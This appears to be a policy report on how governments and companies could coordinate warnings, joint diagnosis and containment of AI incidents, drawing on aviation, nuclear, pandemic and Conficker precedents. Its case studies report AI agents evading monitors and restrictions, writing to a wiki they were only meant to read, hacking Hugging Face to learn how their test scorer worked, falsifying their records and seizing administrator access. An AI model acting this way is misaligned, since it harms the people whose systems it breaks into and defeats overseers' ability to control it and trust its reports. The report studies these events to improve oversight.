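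During a conflict, the main difficulty is getting the recipient to believe the warning, because a government that had ordered an attack would also have a strong reason to call it a malfunction. The sender should therefore include details the recipient can check. If a drone has malfunctioned, for example, the sender should give its position and radio frequency, along with permission to shoot it down. The US–China incident channel could carry such a message if the two governments agreed on a format beforehand.

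### Why states and companies stay silent

Secrecy can be reasonable. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report because they had asked not to be named and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. Governments have further reasons, since a warning may reveal a secret military project or how an intelligence agency learned of an incident, and rivals learn from it that something has gone wrong. The Omicron flight bans show that even friendly countries may penalise the country that gives the warning.

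Companies also worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, so outsiders don't know how many incidents go unreported. A letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat in the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits, and how many of those events it had disclosed to a government, an affected party or the public. A follow-up letter complained that Anthropic had not answered another question about whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July.

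Legal protection for companies that report incidents, or larger penalties for those that hide them, might encourage reporting. As an invented example, suppose reporting an incident costs $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, while hiding it costs $50 million if someone finds out and nothing otherwise. A company that cares only about money will report if the chance of discovery is above 40%. If legal protection halves the cost of reporting, the threshold falls to 20%. Doubling the penalty for concealment has the same effect, and doing both lowers the threshold to 10%.

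Aviation combines penalties with protection for people who report mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. In 1976 the United States started a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

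The EU's code of practice for AI takes a small step in this direction. Zhang and colleagues note that reporting a serious incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company's lawyers, but it doesn't stop victims from suing or newspapers from covering the incident.

In an AI version of the aviation system, developers could report near misses to a neutral body, which would warn other developers without naming the source. The system should protect developers from being punished for reporting promptly, while leaving regulators free to punish recklessness they can prove from other evidence. The people whose systems were affected would still need to be told directly so they can repair them. Anonymity would be weaker than it is for pilots, because there are so few leading AI companies that readers could often guess which one had filed a report.

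No-blame rules will do less to encourage reporting by states. Governments can promise not to impose sanctions because of a warning, but the International Health Regulations already discouraged unnecessary travel restrictions, and many countries still restricted travel from southern Africa after South Africa reported Omicron. Such a promise also wouldn't make a government comfortable telling a military rival about a failed weapon. A reluctant government is under more pressure to report if an international body can learn about incidents from other sources, as WHO can, because staying silent may not keep the incident secret.

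For AI, that pressure depends on victims noticing the incident. Radiation sets off alarms in neighbouring countries, but a careful intruder may leave no obvious trace. When Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to CyberScoop, two of the three had not detected the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them.

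## Why would every scenario first require a joint diagnosis?

A government that receives a prompt warning may still not know what it is facing. Suppose hundreds of AI agents break into a hospital network and pass each other whatever they find. A runaway system could be behind it, but so could criminals who rented an ordinary model, a foreign intelligence agency, or a company whose test has gone wrong. The hospital's logs might look much the same in all four cases, but the sensible responses would be quite different:

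| Explanation | Sensible first response | What happens if the explanation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Runaway system** | Halt it and isolate the networks it has reached | Hospitals and businesses lose services over an ordinary crime |
| **Criminal use** | Suspend accounts, seize servers, make arrests | Copies of a runaway system spread while police look for a culprit |
| **State operation** | Contact the other government, strengthen defences, consider retaliation | An innocent state faces an accusation and may retaliate |
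| **Harmless fault** | Ask the operator to stop and repair it | A real attacker gains time |

*Joint diagnosis* means that several parties establish together what is happening in an ambiguous event before they choose a response. They need to know enough to choose between the responses in the table, but they don't have to be certain or settle who is legally responsible.

A government that tried to diagnose an incident alone would usually have only part of the evidence. Separate diagnoses can also lead to conflicting responses. If one country attributes an attack to a runaway AI system and abruptly disconnects its military networks, a rival that blames that country for the attack might think it is preparing for war. Players in RAND's cyberattack exercise favoured incompatible responses even though they were all advising the same president.

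Two incidents in 2026 show how difficult diagnosis can be even when one company runs all the agents involved.

### Messages on a German wiki

In May 2026, AI agents started writing on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received only about twenty edits in the previous decade. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, puts the total at about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. The agents were working on timed web research, and OpenAI had meant them to read the internet but not write to it. They shared answers, along with advice on getting around restrictions and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, agents made backups.

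The public learned of this from outsiders. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and several colleagues were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Without access to OpenAI's records, they worked from the wiki's edits and server logs. Reuters published the findings on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

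The researchers had three main reasons to suspect OpenAI. About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", although anyone could have chosen those. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The best evidence was the timing of visits from OpenAI's own network addresses. In the timeline in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), those addresses appeared on 21–22 June, and the agents' activity died out on 22 June.

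OpenAI confirmed the link only after the Reuters story. Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said company officials had known for weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when.

The researchers couldn't determine whether the agents were in training or taking a test. They also don't know how many agents took part, because one agent could use several names. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered the agents' tampering with the site an attempted hack, but OpenAI disagreed.

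Nobody knows how many other sites agents have used in this way. Reuters later reported at least ten more, and Von Arx warned that every estimate was incomplete. Volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that nobody has traced most of the new sites to a company.

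Von Arx thinks OpenAI's agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face in July if the company had disclosed the wiki activity. That is hard to establish. Publicity might have forced OpenAI's leaders to act, but the company's staff saw something very similar before the attack and let it continue.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 27 June a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were leaving each other messages on a shared software store. They had correctly identified the source, but they underestimated its importance:

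| Date (2026) | Who | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| **27 June** | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a test have improvised a message board, but the test can continue |
| **5 July** | OpenAI's incident responders | Someone or something has gained administrator-level control of the software store |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system broke in, but its model and operator are unknown |
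| **20 July** | OpenAI, after contacting Hugging Face | OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible |

After the second alert, OpenAI took the store offline and repaired it. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed testing with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, and about 700 joined the intrusion into Hugging Face.

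The agents' motive would have been very hard to guess from outside. The test asked them to exploit particular weaknesses in software, but its designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly thought would read records of their work for signs of cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

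Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system five days before OpenAI came forward. But the company did not know which model was involved, or whether it was a commercial service or an open-weight model, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked the work, so they switched to GLM, a Chinese model (Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026)).

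The delay mattered because the agents, which Hugging Face cut off on 13 July, went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems before OpenAI detected them on 19 July. The attack also doesn't fit into one row of the first table. It started with a faulty test, but the agents ignored limits they understood, and nobody at OpenAI was controlling them. A government asking only whether this was a fault or a runaway system could have defended either answer.

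### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI then invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

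They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They couldn't run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The terms of the inquiry left out much of what a diagnosis would need. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, which missed the wiki activity by four days and excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day. This is a reasonable starting point for explaining one attack, but it prevented the investigators from learning whether the attack was part of a pattern. The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour arose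 in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings but admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some decisions about editing and redaction. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. He wanted dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they needed.

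The evidence was incomplete, with records covering a little over 90% of agents' activity on the main message board. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, although the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments. Agents had also gained administrator access to the message board's system before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. The investigators think agents probably didn't alter the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

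### Was there really a coordinated swarm?

In the July attack, one agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Simon, who studies how people communicate in disasters, compares this to strangers organising themselves after an earthquake, although it is easy to describe as the work of an organised group with a leader.

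Wijk and colleagues are more cautious because they could not read most of the records themselves. Many were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. Its analysis often repeated the agents' view of events uncritically, and the investigators warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They also could not be sure that the model had analysed the evidence honestly.

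The figures for the apparent leader are open to much interpretation. This agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Some agents refused to take part, and Simon notes that the hierarchy was temporary and fragile. Simon also notes that agents independently invented some of the same conventions. Shared training or instructions could explain these matching conventions without much planning.

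The right response depends on how much the agents coordinated. If they depended on a leader, stopping it might have ended the attack. If hundreds of copies of the same model independently produced the same plan in the same environment, stopping one would have changed little, and the next test could go wrong in the same way. Exaggerating the coordination could also mislead a foreign government, which might infer a command structure and suspect that humans were in charge.

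### Three existing ways to investigate together

The treaty banning nuclear tests has the best system for sharing raw evidence. It opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, but most of the 337 planned stations and laboratories in its monitoring network are already running. They detect vibrations, sound waves and radioactive particles. A centre in Vienna sends the data and its own analysis to all participating states, but under the treaty each state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

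Different sensors can support or contradict each other. When North Korea tested a weapon in February 2013, seismic stations detected the explosion within minutes. Radioactive gases that could confirm it was nuclear reached a Japanese station 55 days later. North Korea had already announced the test, but the gases would have been important if the country had denied it.

AI incidents produce nothing like a seismic wave, which everyone can record. Most of the evidence is on private computers, and collecting it centrally would expose customers' data and companies' secrets. A shared system could still collect narrower information, such as the times of unusual activity and the network addresses involved. Such information would have helped in July, when Hugging Face could see the intrusion and OpenAI could see the agents.

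Aviation has better rules for giving outsiders access. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, normally puts the country where an accident happened in charge of the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft can each send a representative, who may examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence and be present when investigators read the flight recorders. The investigation's purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and the lead country should send a preliminary report within 30 days.

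These rights don't guarantee a convincing result. Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had the right to lead the investigation even though its forces were responsible. French specialists read the recorders in Paris that July with foreign representatives present, but Canada and Ukraine said Iran's final report left the most important questions unanswered.

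The inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 had weaker rights of access. WHO and China agreed its terms in mid-2020, months after the outbreak, and 17 international experts worked with 17 Chinese experts in Wuhan in January and February 2021. Their report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" and an animal source much more likely. But the international team had asked for the original data on 174 early cases and received only summaries. WHO's director-general said all explanations were still open, and 14 governments criticised the delay and the lack of access. In 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal source. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had still not shared information the group had requested.

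The OpenAI inquiry was more like the Wuhan mission than an air accident investigation, because the organisation under examination helped set the terms after the event. OpenAI did become more open over time, inviting the investigators back twice and giving them more complete data.

### What a joint diagnosis needs

*Preserved records* come first because the rest of the investigation depends on them. OpenAI kept the storage from the software store it took offline on 5 July, but switching to a new one erased messages that agents had left there. The outside investigators saw only one agent's record from before the switch. In a cross-border incident, operators could make a sealed copy before cleaning anything, and deposit its digital fingerprint with a body in another country. Investigators could then check whether anyone had changed the copy, and the foreign body would not need to hold the private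 data.

The parties also need common definitions, because a message board, a swarm and a hack can mean different things to different people. Calcalist quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives a harder example, in which a model copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself. Companies' safety policies have no clear response to such a case, and one government might call it a theft while another called it a loss of control.

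They also need to agree on the rules of the inquiry before an incident, when fair rules should be easier to agree on because nobody knows yet who will be embarrassed. The rules should let investigators follow the evidence beyond the dates originally under investigation, and say what a company or government may keep secret. Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and governments would describe how they would respond to particular scenarios. Filing those plans would expose some disagreements before a crisis, although companies might resist committing themselves.

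*Access for outsiders* has to be a right if investigators are going to report unwelcome findings. An AI version of Annex 13 could give that right to the victim's country, the developer's country and any country hosting the computers involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Rival governments would probably refuse to let each other copy a model. They might let a small team query it on a secure computer that the developer controlled, but the team would need a way to check that it was the right model.

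Finally, a joint diagnosis needs a *trusted technical team* that is capable of doing the work and acceptable to both sides. It would need members from rival countries and AI tools that had no part in the incident. Several models from different developers could analyse the same records, and people could check where their conclusions differed. The models might share some errors, but using several would be safer than relying on one suspect model. The team would also need permission to use tools without the safety restrictions that stopped Hugging Face's investigators.

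The team would have to be on call, because every existing model for such investigations is too slow. A preliminary report that takes 30 days can help prevent the next accident, but it can't guide the response to an attack in progress. Governments would need a rough diagnosis within hours and a full investigation later. In the rough diagnosis, the team might say only that an autonomous system was likely responsible, give a probability, and list the evidence that could change it.

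### How long is a diagnosis worth waiting for?

Suppose governments must choose between isolating networks, diplomacy and police work. The illustrative figures below show the loss from each choice if the cause is an autonomous system, a state or a rogue operator. The last two columns give the expected loss under two sets of probabilities, listed in the same order as the causes.

| Response | Autonomous system | State | Rogue operator | Expected loss at 20%, 30%, 50% | Expected loss at 60%, 20%, 20% |
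|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Isolation** | 10 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 26 |
| **Diplomacy** | 90 | 15 | 40 | 42.5 | 65 |
| **Policing** | 80 | 50 | 5 | 33.5 | 59 |
| **Best response after a correct diagnosis** | 10 | 15 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

With the first set of probabilities, the best choice without a diagnosis is policing, which has an expected loss of 33.5. A correct diagnosis would cut that loss to 9, a reduction of 24.5, by preventing mistakes such as using policing against a system that is copying itself.

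With the second set, isolation is the best choice without a diagnosis, with an expected loss of 26, and a correct diagnosis would cut that to 10. But an autonomous system may spread while governments wait for the diagnosis. If the delay adds *x* to the loss in that case and nothing in the others, the expected loss from waiting is 10 + 0.6*x*. If *x* exceeds about 27, governments would do better to isolate the networks immediately.

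A real diagnosis can be wrong, so it justifies even less delay. Suppose the team identifies the right cause 80% of the time, and its errors are split equally between the other two. With the second set of probabilities, the expected loss after diagnosis rises from 10 to 22, and waiting becomes a mistake once it adds more than about 7 to the loss in the autonomous case. With the first set, the same diagnosis lowers the expected loss to 17.9 and is worth waiting for unless the delay adds more than 78.

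Governments should sometimes act before they have a diagnosis. The more strongly they suspect a runaway system, the riskier it is to wait, even though knowing the cause would still help. They can often isolate one data centre while the diagnostic team works, instead of shutting everything down or doing nothing. If the operators can copy the evidence quickly, they should do so before they switch anything off, since a shutdown may erase whatever is in the computers' memory.

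### Diagnosing gradual loss of control

The same logic applies to gradual loss of control. Suppose a tax office performs much worse than before when tested without AI. Its staff may have lost their skills, the government may have cut staff, or the tax law may have become more complicated. Each cause would need a different remedy (retraining, recruitment or simpler laws), so officials need to know the cause before they spend much money. Comparing several countries would help. If the decline appeared only where offices had automated heavily, AI would be a more likely explanation.

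Diagnosing gradual loss of control differs from investigating an attack because there is no intruder to identify, and the evidence comes from years of statistics and tests instead of logs that may disappear overnight. The investigators would be economists, statisticians and people who know how public offices work, and they would have to repeat their assessment as conditions changed. Measurement has to come first, because without it nobody would know there was anything to diagnose.

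The two jobs could share some rules, especially on definitions and on outsiders' access to company data, but they would need different staff and timetables. An emergency team would not become good at labour statistics during the quiet periods between attacks. The harm from delay also differs. A tax office loses little by spending an extra month finding the cause, but after another five years the people who could have retrained its staff may have retired.

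## What part would AI companies, cloud providers and network operators play?

Investigators, whether security engineers or economists, need evidence held by private companies. When an AI agent misbehaves, its developer has the logs and the model's weights and can close the account behind it. A cloud provider can switch off the computer the agent runs on. Network operators, which carry internet traffic and run the address system, can see where the agent's messages went and block them. A government can order companies to do these things, but it must first know which company to ask, and an Australian order has no direct force in a data centre in the United States.

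Companies also tend to find out first, as OpenAI did with the Medicare break-in and Anthropic with the false tip in Philadelphia.

### How the existing networks operate

Security teams have handled emergencies together since the 1980s. A *computer emergency response team* (CERT) deals with attacks on a particular country, company or university. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers, disabled thousands of them, and Carnegie Mellon University set up the first CERT that November. When another worm spread the following year, the few existing teams had trouble coordinating. In 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 800 member teams in over 100 countries, including China's national team, CNCERT/CC.

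FIRST has no authority over how its members respond and relies on vetting and reputation. Existing members have to sponsor a new team and check how it works. Senders mark each message with a colour that shows how widely it may be shared, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone). The colours aren't legally binding, but a team that ignores them will soon stop receiving messages. An analyst who knows the right person abroad can get help within minutes, although nobody is obliged to answer.

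*Information sharing and analysis centres* do similar work, each for one industry. American companies began forming them after a presidential directive in 1998, and the one for finance now has members in dozens of countries. When a bank reports an attack, the centre can remove the bank's name before warning the others. Mengesha sees a precedent for AI in these standing channels and the government agencies that lead each sector. The White House called for an AI centre of this kind in July 2025.

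The companies that build the most capable models have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was not one of the six. The Forum has published little about what the companies share, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works.

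### The Conficker Working Group

The best precedent for a joint halt by private organisations is the campaign against Conficker, a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008. Every day, all the infected computers generated the same list of 250 new internet addresses and contacted them for instructions, so the worm's author could control millions of machines by registering one address on the list. Researchers worked out how the worm chose its addresses and started registering them before the author could.

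In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition to do this systematically. The Conficker Working Group included security firms, university researchers, companies that run domains such as .com, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the address system. China's domain registry, CNNIC, took part too. The group had no treaty or statute behind it and worked largely through mailing lists and telephone calls.

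The author responded with a version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 top-level domains, most of them national ones such as .uk. The group had less than a month to persuade registries around the world to block the addresses, and most of the national registries had no contract that obliged them to help. Blocking only some of the addresses would have been nearly useless, because each infected machine would try 500 of them a day, or 1%. In a network of five million machines, a single unblocked address would have reached about 50,000.

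Most registries cooperated, and the group largely kept the author from using the addresses. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and in April some machines received new software that way. The group was much less successful at cleaning up the infected computers, because they belonged to millions of people it couldn't contact. Many stayed infected for years.

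An escaped AI model could run on fewer computers than the Conficker worm, since a large model needs expensive chips that few people own. Cloud providers would therefore be more useful to contact than domain registries. Responders might also have less time than they had with Conficker. The coalition against the worm formed about three months after it appeared, which is longer than some fast takeover scenarios last.

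### What they could do in each scenario

| Network | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CERTs and FIRST** | Tell victims how to recognise and remove a copy | Little | Reach a rival's technicians when diplomats aren't talking |
| **Sector centres** | Warn hospitals, banks and power companies | Organise trials without AI; show which industries depend on one supplier | Share defences against attacks in progress |
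| **Frontier Model Forum** | Tell other developers how a model escaped | Agree on common definitions for usage figures | Little without Chinese members |
| **Cloud and network operators** | Find copies and cut them off | Provide totals for AI use by sector | Preserve evidence of where an attack came from |

The first column is the fullest because a fast takeover most resembles the problems these networks already handle. OpenAI's Control Room can stop only the company's own jobs, so stopping a copy elsewhere would depend on whoever owned the computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell roughly 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure services, so the first few calls would be easy, but dealing with the smaller providers would be harder. Suppose copies are running at ten providers, each with an independent 90% chance of finding and stopping its copy within an hour. All ten would succeed only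 35% of the time. If drills raised each provider's chance to 99%, the chance that all ten succeed would rise to 90%.

Companies can help least with measuring AI's political influence. A cloud provider might know that a ministry's AI bill had tripled, but not whether ministers still rejected some of the advice AI gave them. AI companies also have a conflict of interest, because the results might show that governments depend too much on them. Companies can provide data, but statistical agencies and independent researchers should choose the measures and interpret the results.

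In a conflict, links between technicians could be valuable because they are routine and fairly apolitical. In 2015, a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly harm each other's emergency response teams or use their own teams for attacks.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a discovery that affected every country. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses didn't affect the US post-quantum standards, newer encryption designed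 to resist quantum computers. They didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how quickly they first reported the weaknesses.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks, dating back to the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American codebreaking agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause. Anthropic has held back such research since October and Google since November, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

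On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to post-quantum encryption immediately. A group of technology companies endorsed the advice the same day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) counts eight of them, while *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* (Robinson, 2026) names nine.

| Who | How they learned of the weaknesses | When |
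|---|---|---|
| **NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation** | From the AI companies | During talks that began in the summer |
| **Cloudflare, a large network operator** | From a private briefing | By 2 December |
| **Britain's National Cyber Security Centre** | From its American partner, through classified channels | By 3 December |
| **European Union officials** | Apparently from public warnings and the press | As the news broke |
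| **Most other governments and companies** | From the NSA's announcement | 2 December |

Britain was better placed than most countries but still depended on Washington. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, confirmed the discovery was new and valid but said questions about who had made it were "for NSA". Zerkalo.az (2026), summarising a Politico article, reports that European officials had to assess the risk and reassure the public without enough reliable information. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europe to get the most important details late. The published accounts mention no warning to China. American intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research, according to VandeHei.

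Even American civilian experts seem to have lacked information. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, published one brief statement that named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the secret findings. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

There was a good case for telling a government first. A company can often fix a software flaw in days, but replacing encryption takes years, and Britain's deadline for doing so in its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Full details would have helped attackers during that time. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher, because neither threatened a system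 in use.

The case for withholding even the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. Cloudflare's chief executive told people to assume that both main kinds of encryption used on the web were affected. Soghoian describes how a specialist drew a narrower conclusion from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out, and a capable adversary could do the same. Meanwhile, many people confused the secret findings with an unrelated paper that Anthropic published two days before the NSA's warning, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

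Companies have also told customers before their own government. In 2017 researchers warned Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, two serious flaws in computer processors. Intel told selected customers, reportedly including Lenovo and Alibaba in China, but the US government learned of the flaws only when the news broke in January 2018. No rule set the order in either case, so who could prepare depended largely on the companies' commercial and political ties.

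### Competition law and liability

Rival companies that discuss when to train or release a product may break competition law, but sharing technical warnings is usually safer. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and a 2015 law protected companies from antitrust claims and many other lawsuits for sharing it. But Congress let that law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it for only a few months, which gives companies little reason to build a permanent system around it.

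The 2015 law covered signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not an agreement to stop training models. Such an agreement is closer to what competition law exists to prevent, and OpenAI's chief executive has already helped provoke a lawsuit by supporting a slowdown. The pauses in cryptography research may have avoided some of this legal risk because the NSA requested them and the companies didn't need to make a deal with each other.

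Oil provides a precedent for a wider exemption. Since the 1970s, American law has given oil companies a limited antitrust defence when they help carry out the International Energy Agency's plans for a supply emergency, with officials supervising their meetings. A similar defence for AI companies could cover joint halts and the conditions for restarting. It would apply only after a government had declared an emergency, so that companies couldn't use it to fix release dates. It would protect them only under American law, so the European Union and other large markets would need their own versions.

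Customers' privacy is another legal problem. The US Stored Communications Act lets online services volunteer the contents of messages to a government agency when someone's life is in danger, but only American agencies count. It is unclear how far the Act applies to an AI agent's logs, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to send them abroad. Companies could usually avoid the problem by sharing an attacker's network address and methods without any messages. Investigators who needed the messages themselves would still have to go through an American agency or a court.

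### Secrecy and national loyalty

The NSA is considering much tighter control of AI research on codebreaking. Its proposals include security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look at significant findings. The Jerusalem Post reports that it is unclear whether these would become formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts believe the controls would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

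Giving the NSA a first look is a problem for other countries because the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it might want to use a weakness before others repair it. European officials already fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge whether European systems are secure, as Clark and Roussi (2026) report in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. That would help people outside the intelligence agencies understand a threat, but the NSA could still decide what NIST was allowed to know.

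China has had a rule of this kind since 2021. Companies must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and nobody may send details of an unpublished flaw abroad except to the product's maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

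If both governments insist on being told first, an engineer who sees an attack on the other country may have to wait for permission to warn the victim. Politics can also disrupt the networks. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and it suspended all its Russian and Belarusian member teams in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. It therefore lost contact with some teams just as relations became more dangerous.

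One remedy would be a short list of facts that companies could always send abroad without permission, such as which system is under attack, how to recognise the attacker and how to stop it. China's exception for product makers shows that even a strict rule can allow this. But a government that expected a war might withdraw its consent, and a company would probably comply.

### Companies that investigate themselves

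The company with the best evidence about an incident is often the one responsible for it. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the attack on Hugging Face, but other researchers have to work from what those investigators and the company chose to publish. Simon, for instance, had no access to the agents' full transcripts.

Rival AI companies could inspect each other, and few outsiders have as much relevant expertise. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). But those tests covered publicly available models, and the model that broke into the Medicare statistics service was internal. Two companies that regularly inspect each other may also become lenient.

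Companies also have a weak financial incentive to pause a model to protect everyone, because the company that pauses bears most of the cost and gets a small part of the benefit. Mengesha adds that companies like to keep their plans vague, because firm commitments would weaken their position with regulators and competitors. Under his proposed registry of emergency plans, companies with good plans would therefore get access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies might also have to post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act when a trigger in their own plan was met.

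The bond would have to be larger than what the company would lose by pausing. If a month's pause cost a company $500 million, it would save money by giving up a $100 million bond and carrying on. Someone would also have to prove that the trigger had been met, probably with evidence from the company's own logs.

### Bringing in Chinese companies

The Frontier Model Forum's six members in 2025 were all American. A warning sent through it would not reach Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are used worldwide, or the Chinese cloud providers that might be hosting an escaped copy of an AI.

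Earlier cooperation suggests this could change. China's domain registry helped to block Conficker, CNCERT/CC belongs to FIRST, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments alongside OpenAI and Google at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open-weight models would be a sensible place to start, because American companies need to know about flaws in the Chinese models they run. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, used a Chinese model in July.

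American companies would be reluctant to share much more. They believe Chinese rivals have copied capabilities from their models, and a description of how someone got around a safeguard could help those rivals copy more. Export controls might forbid some exchanges, and Chinese companies would probably need their government's approval to take part.

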